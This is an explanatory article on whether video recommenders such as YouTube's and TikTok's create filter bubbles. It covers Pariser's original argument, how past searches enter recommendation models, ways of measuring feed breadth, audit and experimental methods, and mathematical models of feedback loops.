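# How Video Recommendations Use Past Searches, and Whether They Create Filter Bubbles

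## What a filter bubble is and how one could form

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders items for a person who has not asked for a particular one. Personalisation means showing different people different items because of data the platform holds about them. On a video platform such as YouTube or TikTok, these data usually include a watch history (the videos a person has played) and a search history (the queries they have typed). A person is in a filter bubble when personalisation leaves them seeing mostly material that matches the interests or views they already had. People have worried about filter bubbles since 2011, and researchers have disagreed for nearly as long about whether they exist.

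A video platform can personalise videos in four places. The homepage shows a selection of videos when a person opens the site. The "up next" list appears while a video is playing and suggests what to watch after it. The short-video feed, such as YouTube's Shorts feed or TikTok's For You page, plays one vertical clip after another. The For You page cannot work without a record of the user's activity, according to *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026). The fourth place is the search results page, where the person types what they want but the platform still decides the order of the results. YouTube says it relies mainly on watch history for the homepage and mainly on the current video for "up next", so a finding about one of these places may not hold for another.

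A past search can affect both later search results and homepage recommendations. Suppose someone looks up exercises for a sore knee. When they search for "running" the next day, rehabilitation videos rank higher than they would for a stranger. When they later open the homepage without searching, a physiotherapist's video is recommended. In its help page *Manage your recommendations & search results*, YouTube acknowledges both effects and suggests turning history off while researching, say, a school project on a subject you don't care about. These effects are hard to separate from those of ordinary viewing, because people who search usually go on to watch something, and the platform records that as well.

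### Pariser's argument

The term comes from *The Filter Bubble*, a 2011 book by Eli Pariser, an American activist and former director of the political group MoveOn.org. The idea began with web search. In an interview, The Marginalian's *The Filter Bubble* (2011), Pariser recalled reading a Google blog post announcing that search was now personalised for everyone. He had thought everybody got the same results, but when he and a friend tried it, their results were almost entirely different.

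Eli Pariser's best-known example, which he told on the radio in WNYC Studios' *The Filter Bubble*, concerns two people who searched for "BP" during the oil company's spill in the Gulf of Mexico. One got news of the spill and its environmental consequences, and the other got investment information. He also noticed that conservatives he had deliberately befriended on Facebook had disappeared from his feed. Facebook had filtered the feed based on his clicks, and he clicked on progressive links.

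Pariser reasoned that websites sell more advertising when what they show is more relevant to each visitor. So they build what he calls prediction engines in *Cause for Concern*, an extract from the book. These extrapolate from what you and people like you have done. YouTube was already on his list of sites that did this. Such an engine favours whatever a person is likely to click, which is a poor guide to what the person needs to know. Pariser granted that people have always picked media to suit themselves, but he thought three things were new. You are alone in your bubble, whereas even a golf channel has an audience with something in common. You can't see the bubble, since Google does not tell you who it thinks you are. And you don't choose to enter it the way you choose to turn on Fox News. In a *New York Times* article, excerpted in Who Built America?'s *The Filter Bubble*, he argued that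 democracy depends on citizens who can engage with several viewpoints, and that an internet that reflects only your established view limits that.

This was thin evidence, because a few friends comparing screens cannot show how common such differences are, or whether they follow political lines. Albert, Leysen and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Studying the Same Filter Bubble?*, add that Pariser wrote a lot about the dangers but rather little about how a bubble would arise, and that he used the term for several worries, including the loss of chance discoveries, the reinforcement of one's own ideas and a steady supply of gossip. Zuiderveen Borgesius, Trilling and colleagues (2016) reviewed the early research in *Should we worry about filter bubbles?* and found little empirical reason to worry. Bruns's 2019 review, *Filter bubble*, went further, concluding that people who use search engines and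 social media seem to see centrist content that is, if anything, more varied than what other people see. Both reviews came before most of the large studies of video platforms, so they cannot settle the question for YouTube or TikTok.

### Bubbles, echo chambers and selective exposure

A person is in a filter bubble when a platform picks one-sided videos for him without his asking. He might also watch political videos from only one side because he looks up channels that share his views, which researchers call selective exposure, or because he spends his time online among like-minded people who pass the same videos around, which is an echo chamber. *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) credits Cass Sunstein with popularising the term "echo chamber" in 2001. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues distinguish self-selected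 personalisation, where people actively choose what they receive, from pre-selected personalisation, where an algorithm chooses without any deliberate choice by the user.

Filter bubbles and selective exposure can overlap. Facebook hid Pariser's conservative friends because he wasn't clicking on them, so his own example is partly one of selective exposure. Writers also define "filter bubble" differently. Bruns's definition, one of several collected by Stray and colleagues, is a group of people who prefer to communicate with each other and exclude outsiders. Most other writers would call that an echo chamber. Michiels and colleagues, quoted in *Change Your Perspective, Widen Your Worldview!* (2025), give a definition that is easier to test. They define a filter bubble as a decrease over time in the diversity of a user's recommendations, along any dimension, caused by the choices of the parties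 involved in the recommending. This definition excludes a feed that was narrow from the first day.

A filter bubble could form through what Stray and colleagues describe as a feedback loop, in which recommendations shape behaviour and that behaviour trains later recommendations. For example, someone opens a feed of ten videos and plays only the two about a tax protest. The recommender, built at least partly to increase engagement, includes four protest videos in the next ten. The viewer now sees more of the protest and less of everything else, and comes to care about it or side with it. They skip the other videos more consistently, and the next ten include six about the protest. The feed may not narrow until it holds nothing else (later mathematical models give the conditions under which it does), because the platform may add variety on purpose, viewing time is limited, and friends and family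 also have some influence. The platform also controls only the link from what people play to what it shows them, since the rest of the cycle depends on how people react to what they see.

### Three separate claims

Critics of video platforms tend to make three claims together. The first is that recommendations narrow the range of topics, sources or viewpoints a person is shown. The second is that recommendations lead people down a "rabbit hole" of increasingly extreme material. The third is that these effects change people's opinions, or their feelings about opponents, and so drive them further apart.

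Any of these could be true without the others. A feed can narrow to chess openings without changing the viewer's politics. A feed can also become more extreme and broader at once, if someone who used to watch mild conservative commentary starts to get conspiracy videos from both ends of the political spectrum. And a person can watch partisan videos for a month without changing their mind, most obviously if they already agreed with the videos.

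Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, argue that to demonstrate a rabbit hole, researchers must show both that a person's preferences lead the system to supply congenial videos, meaning ones that share the person's political leaning, and that those videos then become more extreme over time. Many studies of YouTube had looked only at whether the system supplied congenial videos. Liu, Hu and colleagues also distinguish between what a platform recommends, what people choose to watch, and how watching affects their attitudes.

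Researchers also use "filter bubble" to mean different things. Albert and colleagues coded 40 empirical studies and found that some looked for the bubble in what the system displays, others in what users click on, and others in what users come to prefer. Two studies can therefore reach opposite conclusions about "the filter bubble" and both be right. Stray and colleagues would take filter bubbles seriously only if they change what people think or feel. That seems too strict, because someone who never finds out that a subject exists has lost something even if their opinions stay the same. This was one of Pariser's original complaints.

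### The counterfactual problem

Suppose the records show that seven of the last ten political videos a woman watched were conservative. Whether the recommender caused that depends on what she would have watched without it, which is called the counterfactual. If her own searches and subscriptions would have led her to four conservative videos, the recommender added three. If they would have led her to nine, the recommender made her viewing more balanced, even though the record is the same. The counterfactual can't be observed directly, because nobody can observe the same person with and without recommendations at the same time.

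Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) argue in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* that neither of the usual methods separates the recommender's effect from users' own preferences. Studies that track real people's browsing record what people clicked but not what the platform offered. Tests with automated accounts do record what the platform offered, but showing that a bot reached slanted videos by following recommendations proves little if a similar person who ignored them would have watched videos just as slanted.

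In their own design, the researchers use the viewing histories of real people from a panel of 87,988 American desktop users, recorded between October 2021 and December 2022. Four bots first watch the same 60 videos from one person's history, so YouTube has the same information about each bot. One bot then watches the next 60 videos that the person watched, while the other three choose 60 videos by fixed rules, such as always playing the top "up next" suggestion. The researchers subtract the average partisanship of the videos on a rule-following path from that of the videos on the person's path, and treat the difference as the person's own preference.

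This is a much better comparison than a bot on its own, but it still doesn't show what people would watch without recommendations. The real person presumably reached some of those 60 videos by clicking on suggestions, so the recommender had already partly shaped the path used to represent their preferences.

### Measuring breadth

To test a claim about narrowing, researchers need a number for breadth, and many use Shannon entropy. Sort the videos into categories, write *p* for the share of videos in each category, and compute

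H = −Σ *p* ln *p*

where ln is the natural logarithm and the sum runs over the categories. H is zero when every video falls in one category, and it is highest when the videos are spread evenly.

If ten videos are split evenly among five political categories (far left, left, centre, right and far right), each category's share is 0.2 and the entropy is H = −5 × 0.2 × ln 0.2 = 1.61, the maximum for five categories. If six videos are in one category and one is in each of the others, the six contribute −0.6 × ln 0.6 = 0.31 and the four single videos contribute 0.23 each, for a total of 1.23. Raising *e* to the power of H gives the number of equally filled categories that would be just as varied, which is easier to picture. That number is 5 for the even set and about 3.4 for the uneven one.

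The lopsided set has an entropy of 1.23 whether the six videos are centrist or far-right. Entropy measures only the breadth of recommendations, so a drop in entropy is not evidence that they have become more extreme.

Comparing scores from different papers also takes care, because some papers use different scales. Some use logarithms to base 2, which turns 1.61 into 2.32. Others divide by the logarithm of the number of categories, so that scores run from 0 to 1. *Does Offline Political Segregation Affect the Filter Bubble?* (2014), a study of Twitter, uses the 0-to-1 scale and gives the example of a user who receives 20 tweets from every political category but retweets from only one. The tweets received score 1 and the retweets score 0, so all of the narrowing in this example comes from the user's own choices.

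The choice of categories can reverse a result. For *Gender Bias in YouTube Exposure*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 160 automated accounts on YouTube. Half watched mostly cars, sport and gaming ("male-coded"), and half watched mostly how-to videos and personal blogs ("female-coded"). Under YouTube's own video categories, the male-coded accounts got broader recommendations (2.79 against 2.68 in base 2). When the researchers regrouped the same videos into three classes (the account's main interests, politics, and everything else), the male-coded accounts got narrower recommendations (1.32 against 1.40). *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) cites work on a "deep filter bubble", in which variety across broad categories hides convergence within their subcategories.

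The average also depends on whom it includes. In a field experiment on podcast recommendations at Spotify, *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020), anyone who played no podcasts had an entropy of zero. Personalised recommendations led more people to play some, which could raise the average even if each listener's choices had narrowed. Among people who would have listened either way, greater personalisation lowered entropy.

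### What each kind of study can show

A mathematical model shows how a feedback loop would behave if people and software followed rules chosen by the modeller. It can establish that a filter bubble is possible, and under what conditions, but not whether real people and software follow those rules.

An audit tests a platform from outside. Researchers usually vary what goes into a system they cannot inspect and record what comes out (Escher, Yrysov and colleagues, *Empire Amplifier*, 2026). On video platforms, they often use sock-puppet accounts, which are automated accounts that imitate users. If two accounts differ only in one past search, and their homepages then differ by more than those of two identical accounts, the search caused the extra difference. The identical pair is necessary because YouTube's recommendations vary somewhat even between accounts with the same history. Audits can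 produce results that a simple bubble theory would not predict. For example, Escher and colleagues found that an account that had watched a run of Kyrgyz-language cartoons was likely to get fewer Kyrgyz recommendations than an account with no history. But bots have no opinions, so audits that use them cannot measure whether recommendations change people's minds. Stray and colleagues also warn that results from bots that click by a rigid rule, or at random, can greatly overestimate how much extreme material the platform recommends to people.

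Records of real viewing show what people watched and how many of them watch partisan material at all, but the records alone don't solve the counterfactual problem.

The strongest evidence on changes of opinion comes from experiments in which researchers randomly assign participants different recommendations and then ask their opinions. Older media experiments made people watch a given video. Liu and colleagues object that this measures the video's effect on everyone, including people who would never have chosen it, so they let participants choose from recommendations that the researchers had altered. Each viewing session lasted 15 to 30 minutes, so the results don't capture any effects of years of exposure.

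Researchers can also change something on the platform, by pressing "not interested" or reordering the feed, and observe the effect. These tests show whether a narrowed feed can be widened again, though a feed that widens after someone presses a button may still have been narrow because the user liked it that way.

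## How video platforms use past searches to choose videos

Suppose the person with the sore knee searches YouTube for "knee exercises", watches one of the results and opens the homepage the next morning. As of June 2026, YouTube's help page lists search history as one of eight primary signals for its recommendations, but it explains this in a single sentence and gives no detail about how searches are used. The other signals are watch history, channel subscriptions, likes, dislikes, the "Not interested" and "Don't recommend channel" buttons, and surveys in which viewers rate what they watched. YouTube's system learns from more than 80 billion individual signals every day, so the knee search is only one of many.

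Past searches are a secondary signal on the homepage and in the "up next" list, where watch history and the current video matter more. A YouTube user who turns watch history off and has little earlier history sees a homepage with a search bar and a menu but no recommended videos. YouTube doesn't use their searches to fill the page. This could be a privacy decision rather than a sign that searches predict viewing badly.

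YouTube's recommendations can also draw on Google searches. YouTube lists "Search history across YouTube and Google" among its signals in a leaflet from 2021 or later on how it recommends videos. Someone who searched Google for knee pain, but never searched for it on YouTube, could therefore still be recommended a physiotherapist's video. On its page about managing recommendations, YouTube says only that it "may" use Google Account activity to influence recommendations, search results and notifications. It doesn't specify which Google searches count, or how much they count compared with searches on YouTube.

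### What the 2016 system did with a query

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) is the most detailed public account of how YouTube's software processes a search. It describes the system YouTube ran at the time. YouTube has since replaced large parts of that system, but the paper is still the clearest illustration of how a search can lead to a recommendation.

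The system had two stages. Candidate generation cut millions of videos down to a few hundred that might suit the person. Ranking then scored those videos and put them in order. Each stage was a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting a very large set of numbers that determine its behaviour.

Candidate generation predicted which video a person would watch next from their past activity. The software split each search query into single words and pairs of neighbouring words, so "knee exercises" became "knee", "exercises" and "knee exercises". Each piece had an embedding, a list of numbers set so that similar items have similar lists. In the engineers' experiments, each embedding had 256 numbers, and the system had embeddings for a million videos and a million search terms. The software averaged the embeddings from up to 50 recent searches and did the same for up to 50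 recent watches. It joined the two averages end to end and added facts such as the person's location, device, age and gender. The network then turned the combined data into a single embedding for the user, *u*.

Each video *i* had an embedding as well, *v*ᵢ, and the network estimated the chance that the person would watch it next as

P(i) = exp(*v*ᵢ · *u*) / Σⱼ exp(*v*ⱼ · *u*)

The dot product *v*ᵢ · *u* multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, so it is large when the video resembles what the network predicts this person will watch. Dividing by the sum over all videos *j* makes the chances add up to one. When a person opened the homepage, the software skipped the division and looked for the videos with the largest dot products, because dividing doesn't change the videos' order.

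With two-number embeddings it is possible to do the whole calculation by hand. Let the first number stand for fitness and the second for baking (in a real system the numbers have no such tidy meanings). The person with the sore knee has so far watched only bread videos, with an average embedding of (0.1, 0.8). The three pieces of the query have the embeddings (0.9, 0.1), (0.7, 0.1) and (1.1, 0.1), which average to (0.9, 0.1). Joined end to end, the watch and search averages make (0.1, 0.8, 0.9, 0.1). Now suppose the network has learned to count watching three times as heavily as searching:

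*u* = 3 × (0.1, 0.8) + (0.9, 0.1) = (1.2, 2.5)

The library has three videos: a bread video at (0, 1), a physiotherapy video at (1, 0) and a car review at (0, 0). Their dot products with *u* are 2.5, 1.2 and 0, which gives the bread video a 74% chance of being next, the physiotherapy video 20% and the car review 6%. Without the search, *u* would have been (0.3, 2.4) and the physiotherapy video's chance would have been 10%, so this one search doubled it, though the bread video is still the most likely to be next.

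The knee query had its largest possible effect in that example because it was the person's only search. Suppose they had made 50 searches, and the other 49 were about baking, with an average of (0.1, 0.9). The knee query would then move the search average from (0.1, 0.9) to about (0.12, 0.88), and the physiotherapy video's chance would rise from 5.0% to 5.2%. In a design that averages searches, a single search therefore matters much less for someone who searches often than for a new user. The real network had several further layers that could respond in less regular ways, so this example is only a rough guide to its behaviour.

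### The "taylor swift" problem

The engineers also had to stop the network from relying too much on the latest search. They gave the example of a person who has just searched for "taylor swift" and will probably watch one of the search results next. A network that receives the latest query can therefore do well in training by predicting the videos on that results page. But it would then fill the person's homepage with the same results they had just left, and Covington and colleagues reported that such homepages performed very poorly.

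The engineers wanted good recommendations and used predicting the next watch as a stand-in. In this case, the best predictions made a bad homepage. The engineers fixed this by discarding the order of the queries and giving the network an unordered bag of words and word pairs. The network could still use the fact that the person had searched for Taylor Swift at some point, but it no longer received any direct sign that this was their latest search.

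A homepage that repeats your last search is very narrow, and YouTube had a good commercial reason to avoid it. Its fix, which treats past searches as an unordered bag of words, doesn't prevent recommendations from narrowing more slowly, because someone who searches for Taylor Swift every day will still fill the bag with her name.

A search could also change what other people saw. The engineers trained the network on every YouTube watch, including those on other websites that embed YouTube's player, not just those that began with a recommendation. If a few hundred people found an obscure knee video by searching, the network could learn from their viewing and recommend it to similar people who had never searched for it. The engineers wanted this effect because a system trained only on recommended videos would have had difficulty recommending new material and would have relied too heavily on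 what it was already recommending. They also took the same number of training examples from each user so that a small group of very heavy users couldn't dominate the training.

The ranking network then scored the few hundred candidates, so the physiotherapy video might still not appear on the homepage. The Morning Paper's 2016 blog summary, *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations*, explains that ranking by clicks tends to promote deceptive videos that people abandon, so YouTube ranked by expected watch time instead. YouTube trained the network to distinguish clicked recommendations from ignored ones, weighting each click by how long the person then watched.

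Suppose YouTube shows a physiotherapist's lesson 100 times, and five people click on it and watch for four minutes each. The clicks count for 20, the total minutes watched, and the ignored showings count for 95. Dividing 20 by 95 gives 0.21, close to the true average of 0.20 minutes of viewing per showing. A video called "Fix your knee in 30 seconds" gets 20 clicks from 100 showings, but everyone leaves after half a minute. Its figure is 10/80, or 0.125, so it ranks lower despite getting four times as many clicks.

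The ranking network used hundreds of features, and the most important ones described how the person had interacted with the same video or similar ones before. If someone has searched about knees once but has a long history of watching bread videos, this again favours bread videos, because the network has plenty of data on how that person responded to them.

### Semantic IDs and the Gemini-based recommender

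In the 2016 system, the network learned a separate embedding for each video from people's viewing, which works badly for a video nobody has watched yet. YouTube has since moved to semantic IDs, which are short series of codes that software computes from a video's content. In the conference talk *Teaching Gemini to Speak YouTube*, Tandon (2025) explained that the software combines the title, description, transcript, sound and sampled frames into one embedding, then compresses it into eight codes. The first code might represent sport and a later one volleyball, so two volleyball videos share the beginning of their IDs.

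The compression first describes a video roughly, then describes what that description missed. Suppose a video's embedding is (0.9, 0.4). The software finds the nearest entry in a first codebook, say entry 7, which is (1, 0). Subtracting it leaves (−0.1, 0.4). The entry nearest to this remainder in a second codebook might be entry 3, which is (0, 0.5), and subtracting that leaves (−0.1, −0.1). The ID so far is 7-3, and each further code describes a smaller remainder.

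*PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) also uses viewing habits to create semantic IDs, training the compression so that videos people often watch together get similar IDs. PLUM is a method for turning a language model into a recommender, and the version in production at YouTube starts from Gemini, Google's family of language models. Engineers first train Gemini on an equal mix of watch histories and facts about videos, such as titles and descriptions, so that it can handle semantic IDs alongside ordinary words. They then train it to continue a person's list of watched videos by writing out the ID of the next one, much as a chatbot continues a sentence.

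He and colleagues list the model's inputs, in order, as watch history, user features, and features of the video that is currently playing. The watch history can hold roughly the 100 most recent watches, including how long ago the person watched each video and how much of it they watched. Search queries are not listed, although "user features" is a loose term and could include something derived from searches. He and colleagues mention search only as future work, suggesting that the same method be used for personalised search.

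Tandon, a co-author of PLUM, said YouTube knows a user's age, gender and location, the last hundred videos they watched, how deeply they engaged with them, their comments and their subscriptions. When an audience member asked whether the training data also included queries and what people watched after them, Tandon replied that the team had focused more on sequences of watches than on the path from a search to a watch. He said that before settling on semantic IDs, the team had tried getting a model to predict search queries and then using those to fetch videos, but the results weren't good enough.

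The newer model may make recommendations less predictable. Tandon gave the example of a user watching an Olympic highlight. The old system suggested other men's track races, while the Gemini-based one used the person's demographic details and watch history to find related women's races. He and colleagues also counted how many different videos made up 95% of what each model showed. PLUM needed 2.6 times as many as the older model for ordinary videos and 13 times as many for Shorts. But these counts cover all users together, so they would rise even if each person's feed narrowed to a different obscure subject.

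In the latest of these publications, *Tokens are All You Need* (autumn 2026), Li, Yuan and colleagues used semantic IDs to give YouTube's models more information about each video in a person's history without slowing them down. A history of 200 videos with 256 numbers each comes to 51,200 numbers per training example, and semantic IDs take up 50 to 100 times less space. On the watch page, the ranking model received the IDs of the candidate video, the current video and the videos in the watch history. On the homepage, it received all of these except the current video's ID. In a live test, YouTube's measure of satisfied engagement rose by 0.22% on the homepage and 0.80% on the watch page, and Li and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the watch history. They don't name queries as an input either.

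The omission of searches from these papers is only weak evidence that YouTube has stopped feeding them into its recommender. Semantic IDs stand for videos, so a paper about them has little reason to discuss queries. Li and colleagues mention that their retrieval model also uses "other standard user and item features", which they don't list. In the live test of PLUM, the engineers added its suggestions to a pool that other models were filling, and those models may use searches. YouTube's help page still listed search history in June 2026. The papers do support the claim that the recommender now relies mostly on watch history. The knee query probably has its best chance of affecting the homepage through the video that the person watched after typing it.

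### TikTok and Kuaishou

TikTok's statements about searches are not entirely consistent. Its introduction to the For You feed, as of June 2024, describes a system that predicts how likely a person is to like, share, finish or skip each video, and combines the predictions into a score. The system then replaces some of the top-scoring videos if they are too similar, for example because they use the same sound. TikTok lists signals including the videos a person has recently watched, liked or skipped, the accounts they follow, and their region, language and operating system. Searches are not on the list, but TikTok says it is not exhaustive.

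TikTok (2021) told users that liking, saving or commenting on a video they found through search could affect their later recommendations, as could following an account. TikTok's announcement of its "Why this video" feature, reposted by Tabcut, also lists the content people "search for" as a possible reason for a recommendation, alongside what they watch, like and share. This suggests that a search can affect recommendations even if the user doesn't act on the results, though TikTok doesn't explain how.

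Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app with more than 400 million daily users, has published far more about how searching and scrolling affect each other. In *Beyond Relevance* (2024), its engineers reported that people make more than a quarter of their queries while browsing the recommendation feed. Over 80% of the people who search use the app more than 20 days a month, and they watch over 200 videos a day on average. The engineers use this viewing history to interpret short queries such as "Subject Three", which can mean a part of the Chinese driving test or a dance craze.

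Sometimes the app suggests the search. Kuaishou shows a suggested search at the bottom of a video, and tapping it opens a page of results, as *GREAT* (2025) describes. In *OneBar* (2026), researchers from Kuaishou and Zhejiang University built a system that writes these suggestions for shopping videos, and the extra searches led to 20% more orders. Because of such suggestions, a person's searches may not show what they wanted before the recommender got involved. If the feed shows you a video about knee supports and you tap the suggested search underneath, your search history partly records what the platform recommended.

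Researchers have also used Kuaishou's data to build recommenders that take searches as an input. Much of this work relies on KuaiSAR, a public set of search and viewing records from about 26,000 users between 22 May and 10 June 2023. *Enhancing CTR Prediction in Recommendation Domain with Search Query Representation* (2024) uses people's queries to help predict which recommended items they will click. *UniSAR* (2024) models how people switch between searching and scrolling. UniSAR's second test used records from Amazon's Kindle store, which contained no searches, so the researchers generated artificial ones. These research models ran on stored data, so they don't show how Kuaishou's live feed works.

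Such models tend to predict better overall than models without searches, but the improvement may not come from a person's latest search. In *Do Search-Augmented Recommenders Use the Latest Search Episode?*, Ding (2026) tested this with trained models and cases in which the video the person went on to choose was known. He changed only the searches, keeping the viewing history and the competing videos the same, and checked whether the chosen video moved in the ranking. Each case scored 1 if the chosen video came first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on.

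Ding trained UniSAR three times and tested each version on 157,192 cases. The average score across all cases was about 0.34. Blanking out the latest search changed the average score by at most about 0.0002, and he could not distinguish any of the changes from zero. Blanking out the entire search history lowered the score by 0.002 to 0.005 on the 66,139 cases he used for that comparison.

He then replaced each search history with other real searches that were in the same categories and had similar characteristics, such as query length. The chosen video's rank changed in about 44% of cases, but it rose roughly as often as it fell. So the model responded to the searches, but a person's own searches predicted their choices no better than similar ones did. The model may benefit from knowing the general category, such as health, and gain nothing more from a specific search like "knee exercises".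 Ding also points out that the model may perform worse with the searches blanked out because that input is unfamiliar to it.

The test detected search effects that Ding had planted, so it wasn't simply too weak to find any. But the viewing history he held fixed could include videos that the person watched after the search. If someone searches for knee exercises and then watches three physiotherapy videos, those videos already give the model most of the information the query could have added. Ding's result therefore doesn't rule out that searches have a large effect on recommendations by changing what people watch next.

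### What outsiders cannot know

No platform publishes the weight it gives to a search. YouTube says that searches influence recommendations, which would be true whether the knee query changed half the homepage or moved one video down one place. In the toy example, watching counted three times as much as searching, but a real network has no single number like that. The effect of a query depends on the person's other searches, what they have watched and which other videos could fill the space. Even YouTube's engineers would have to measure it by removing the query and comparing the results, a test that outsiders can't run on the real system.

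Outsiders also don't know how long a search affects recommendations. The 2016 experiments used up to 50 recent searches, which could span anywhere from an afternoon to a year depending on the person, and YouTube hasn't published a current figure. It also hasn't disclosed whether it now uses past searches to select candidate videos, to rank them, or both, or how much a search on Google affects recommendations.

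Auditors can measure part of this from outside the platform by comparing paired accounts, but the result depends on what they do with the accounts after the search. If they play none of the results on either account, any extra difference between the homepages comes from the query alone. If they also watch a result on one account, the difference includes the effect of watching. This is closer to what happens to real people, but it no longer isolates the effect of the search.

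## Mathematical models of the feedback loop

A person who clicks slightly more on one topic than another can end up with a feed that is almost entirely about that topic. Whether this happens depends on how the software uses clicks to choose the next videos, and on how the person reacts as the feed narrows. Mathematical models let researchers change one assumption at a time and see what difference it makes.

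### A feed with two topics

Suppose a feed shows equal numbers of videos on topics A and B. The viewer clicks on 60% of the A videos and 50% of the B videos. In the next round, the platform gives each topic the same share of the feed as it had of the clicks. Out of 100 videos, the viewer clicks on 30 about A and 25 about B, so A's new share is 30/55, or 55%. If *s* is A's share in one round, its share in the next is

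s′ = 0.6s / (0.6s + 0.5(1 − s))

Each round multiplies the odds of A (its share divided by B's) by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. The odds start at 1 and reach 1.2¹⁰ = 6.19 after ten rounds, which gives A a share of 6.19/7.19, or 86%. By the entropy measure, the feed has gone from two equally filled topics to the equivalent of 1.5. The odds keep growing, so B eventually almost disappears, even though the viewer would still click on half of any B videos that appeared.

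Suppose the platform fills only four fifths of the slots this way and splits the other fifth evenly between the topics, regardless of the viewer's clicks. Engineers call this exploration. The rule becomes 0.8 times the old formula plus 0.1, and A's share stops changing when s² + 0.1s − 0.5 = 0, which gives s ≈ 0.66.

| Round | A's share, no exploration | A's share, one fifth exploration |
|---|---|---|
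| Start | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 55% | 54% |
| 5 | 71% | 62% |
| 10 | 86% | 65% |
| 20 | 97% | 66% |

Exploration guarantees B only a tenth of the feed, but B ends up with a third, because the viewer clicks on many of those B videos and the recommender then shows more of them. The viewer clicks on 57% of the videos in this mixed feed, compared with 60% if the feed contained only A.

The example assumes that the viewer has fixed tastes, never gets bored and never searches for anything new. Boredom alone can stop the narrowing. Suppose the click rate on A falls by one percentage point for every two points that A's share rises above half. When A reaches 70% of the feed, the viewer clicks on A and B at the same rate, and the shares stay there even without exploration.

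Searching can have the same effect. Suppose that for every 100 recommended videos, the viewer also looks up and watches two videos about B, and the platform counts these as clicks. A's share then settles at 80%. Five searched videos per 100 recommended ones would keep the feed evenly split. If the viewer looked up videos about A instead, the feed would narrow faster than before.

So this feed must narrow to a single topic if the viewer keeps clicking on A at a clearly higher rate than on B, no matter how much of A they see, and nothing outside the loop brings B back. A small feed can also narrow by chance. If the viewer clicks on no B videos in one round, B's share drops to zero and stays there.

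### When watching changes what people like

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, drop the assumption of fixed tastes. They write μₜ(a) for a viewer's interest in item *a* at time *t*, with positive numbers for liking and negative ones for dislike. An item can be a single video or a whole category. They then measure how far the viewer's interests have moved from where they started:

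‖μₜ − μ₀‖ = √( Σₐ (μₜ(a) − μ₀(a))² )

Interests are weakly degenerate if this distance is certain to exceed any given bound eventually, even if it later shrinks (its lim sup is infinite). They are strongly degenerate if the distance is certain to eventually stay above any given bound (its limit is infinite).

In the simplest case, each time the platform shows an item, the viewer's interest in it changes by a fixed rule:

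μₜ₊₁ = (1 + k)μₜ + b

If k = 0.1 and b = 0, an interest of 1 grows to 2.6 after ten showings, and a mild dislike of −1 grows to −2.6. If k = −0.1 and b = 0.05, interest moves towards 0.5 from wherever it started. Interest settles whenever k is between −2 and 0, no matter how often the platform shows the item. Jiang and colleagues' model therefore doesn't imply that every recommender pushes people to extremes.

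They also prove two results for interests that change partly by chance, assuming the platform keeps showing the item forever. Weak degeneracy follows if interest can always rise further above some level and always fall further below it, given a technical continuity condition. For strong degeneracy, they also assume that the size of each step is limited, and that the average step raises very high interest and lowers very low interest by at least some fixed amount.

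Weak degeneracy is very easy to satisfy. An interest that goes up or down by one on each toss of a fair coin meets the condition, because enough tosses will eventually take it past any limit, even though the tosses don't reinforce the viewer's interest. Strong degeneracy is much closer to what critics of recommender systems have in mind. It requires that people who already like something a lot come to like it even more, on average, each time they see it. The theorem can't show whether people respond to videos that way, which is a question about psychology.

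Jiang and colleagues then simulated a viewer who saw five items at a time from a pool of 100, for 5,000 rounds. Clicking an item moved the viewer's interest in it by a small amount specific to that item, and ignoring the item moved interest by the same amount in the opposite direction. Every recommender except one that chose at random soon narrowed its recommendations to five items. The most accurate recommender, which had exact information about the viewer's current interests, drove those interests to extremes faster than two standard algorithms that had to learn from clicks and deliberately tried items they had little data on.

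Exploration is a less dependable remedy here than in the two-topic feed. Adding a little randomness to the exact recommender sped up the drift, because it turned up items whose appeal grew faster than that of the existing top-ranked items. Only larger amounts slowed the drift. Even purely random recommendations eventually led to extremes, because recommending from a fixed pool means repeating items. The best remedy was to combine exploration with a constant supply of new items, so that no item had to be repeated indefinitely. New items didn't help the exact recommender, which kept recommending the same top-ranked ones.

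If the "items" are categories, YouTube's enormous supply of new videos may not solve the problem, because new topics appear much more slowly than new videos. A thousand new chess videos, for example, would add nothing to the pool.

In another model with changing opinions, from *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (2018), the recommendations that distorted a user's opinion more also got more clicks, so a platform that optimises for clicks would have a reason to keep them. But in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025) show mathematically that people who know recommendations influence them can prevent or limit the shift in their opinions by consuming less, and still get some benefit from the platform.

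### Training on the recommender's own results

Platforms regularly retrain their recommenders on recent viewing, much of which began with a recommendation. The data therefore mix what people like with what the software showed them, which is called algorithmic confounding. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) tested how this retraining affects simulated users whose tastes never change.

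The researchers simulated communities of 100 users, with ten new items arriving each round. Each user chose one item per round, based on its position in the list and an imperfect estimate of how much they would enjoy it. The researchers compared four common kinds of recommender with one that chose at random and an ideal one based on every user's true tastes. In one version they trained each recommender once, after 50 rounds, and in the other they retrained it every round from the tenth onwards.

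Chaney and colleagues measured how alike two users had become by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number that either had chosen. If two people have each watched ten videos and five are the same, the score is 5/15, or 0.33. People with similar tastes should choose some of the same items, so the researchers looked for overlap beyond what the ideal recommender produced. When the recommenders were trained only once, users became slightly too alike and then returned to the ideal level. With repeated training, all four common recommenders made users too alike, and the excess kept growing without making them any better off. Users who benefited less from the system also tended to be those whose choices had converged most with those of their closest match.

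This is strong evidence that retraining can cause trouble even when nobody's tastes change. But it concerns people becoming more like each other, which can happen without each person seeing less variety. For example, a thousand people could all watch the same wide mixture of cookery, football and politics. Each user in this simulation also chose exactly one new item every round, so nobody could return to a few old favourites.

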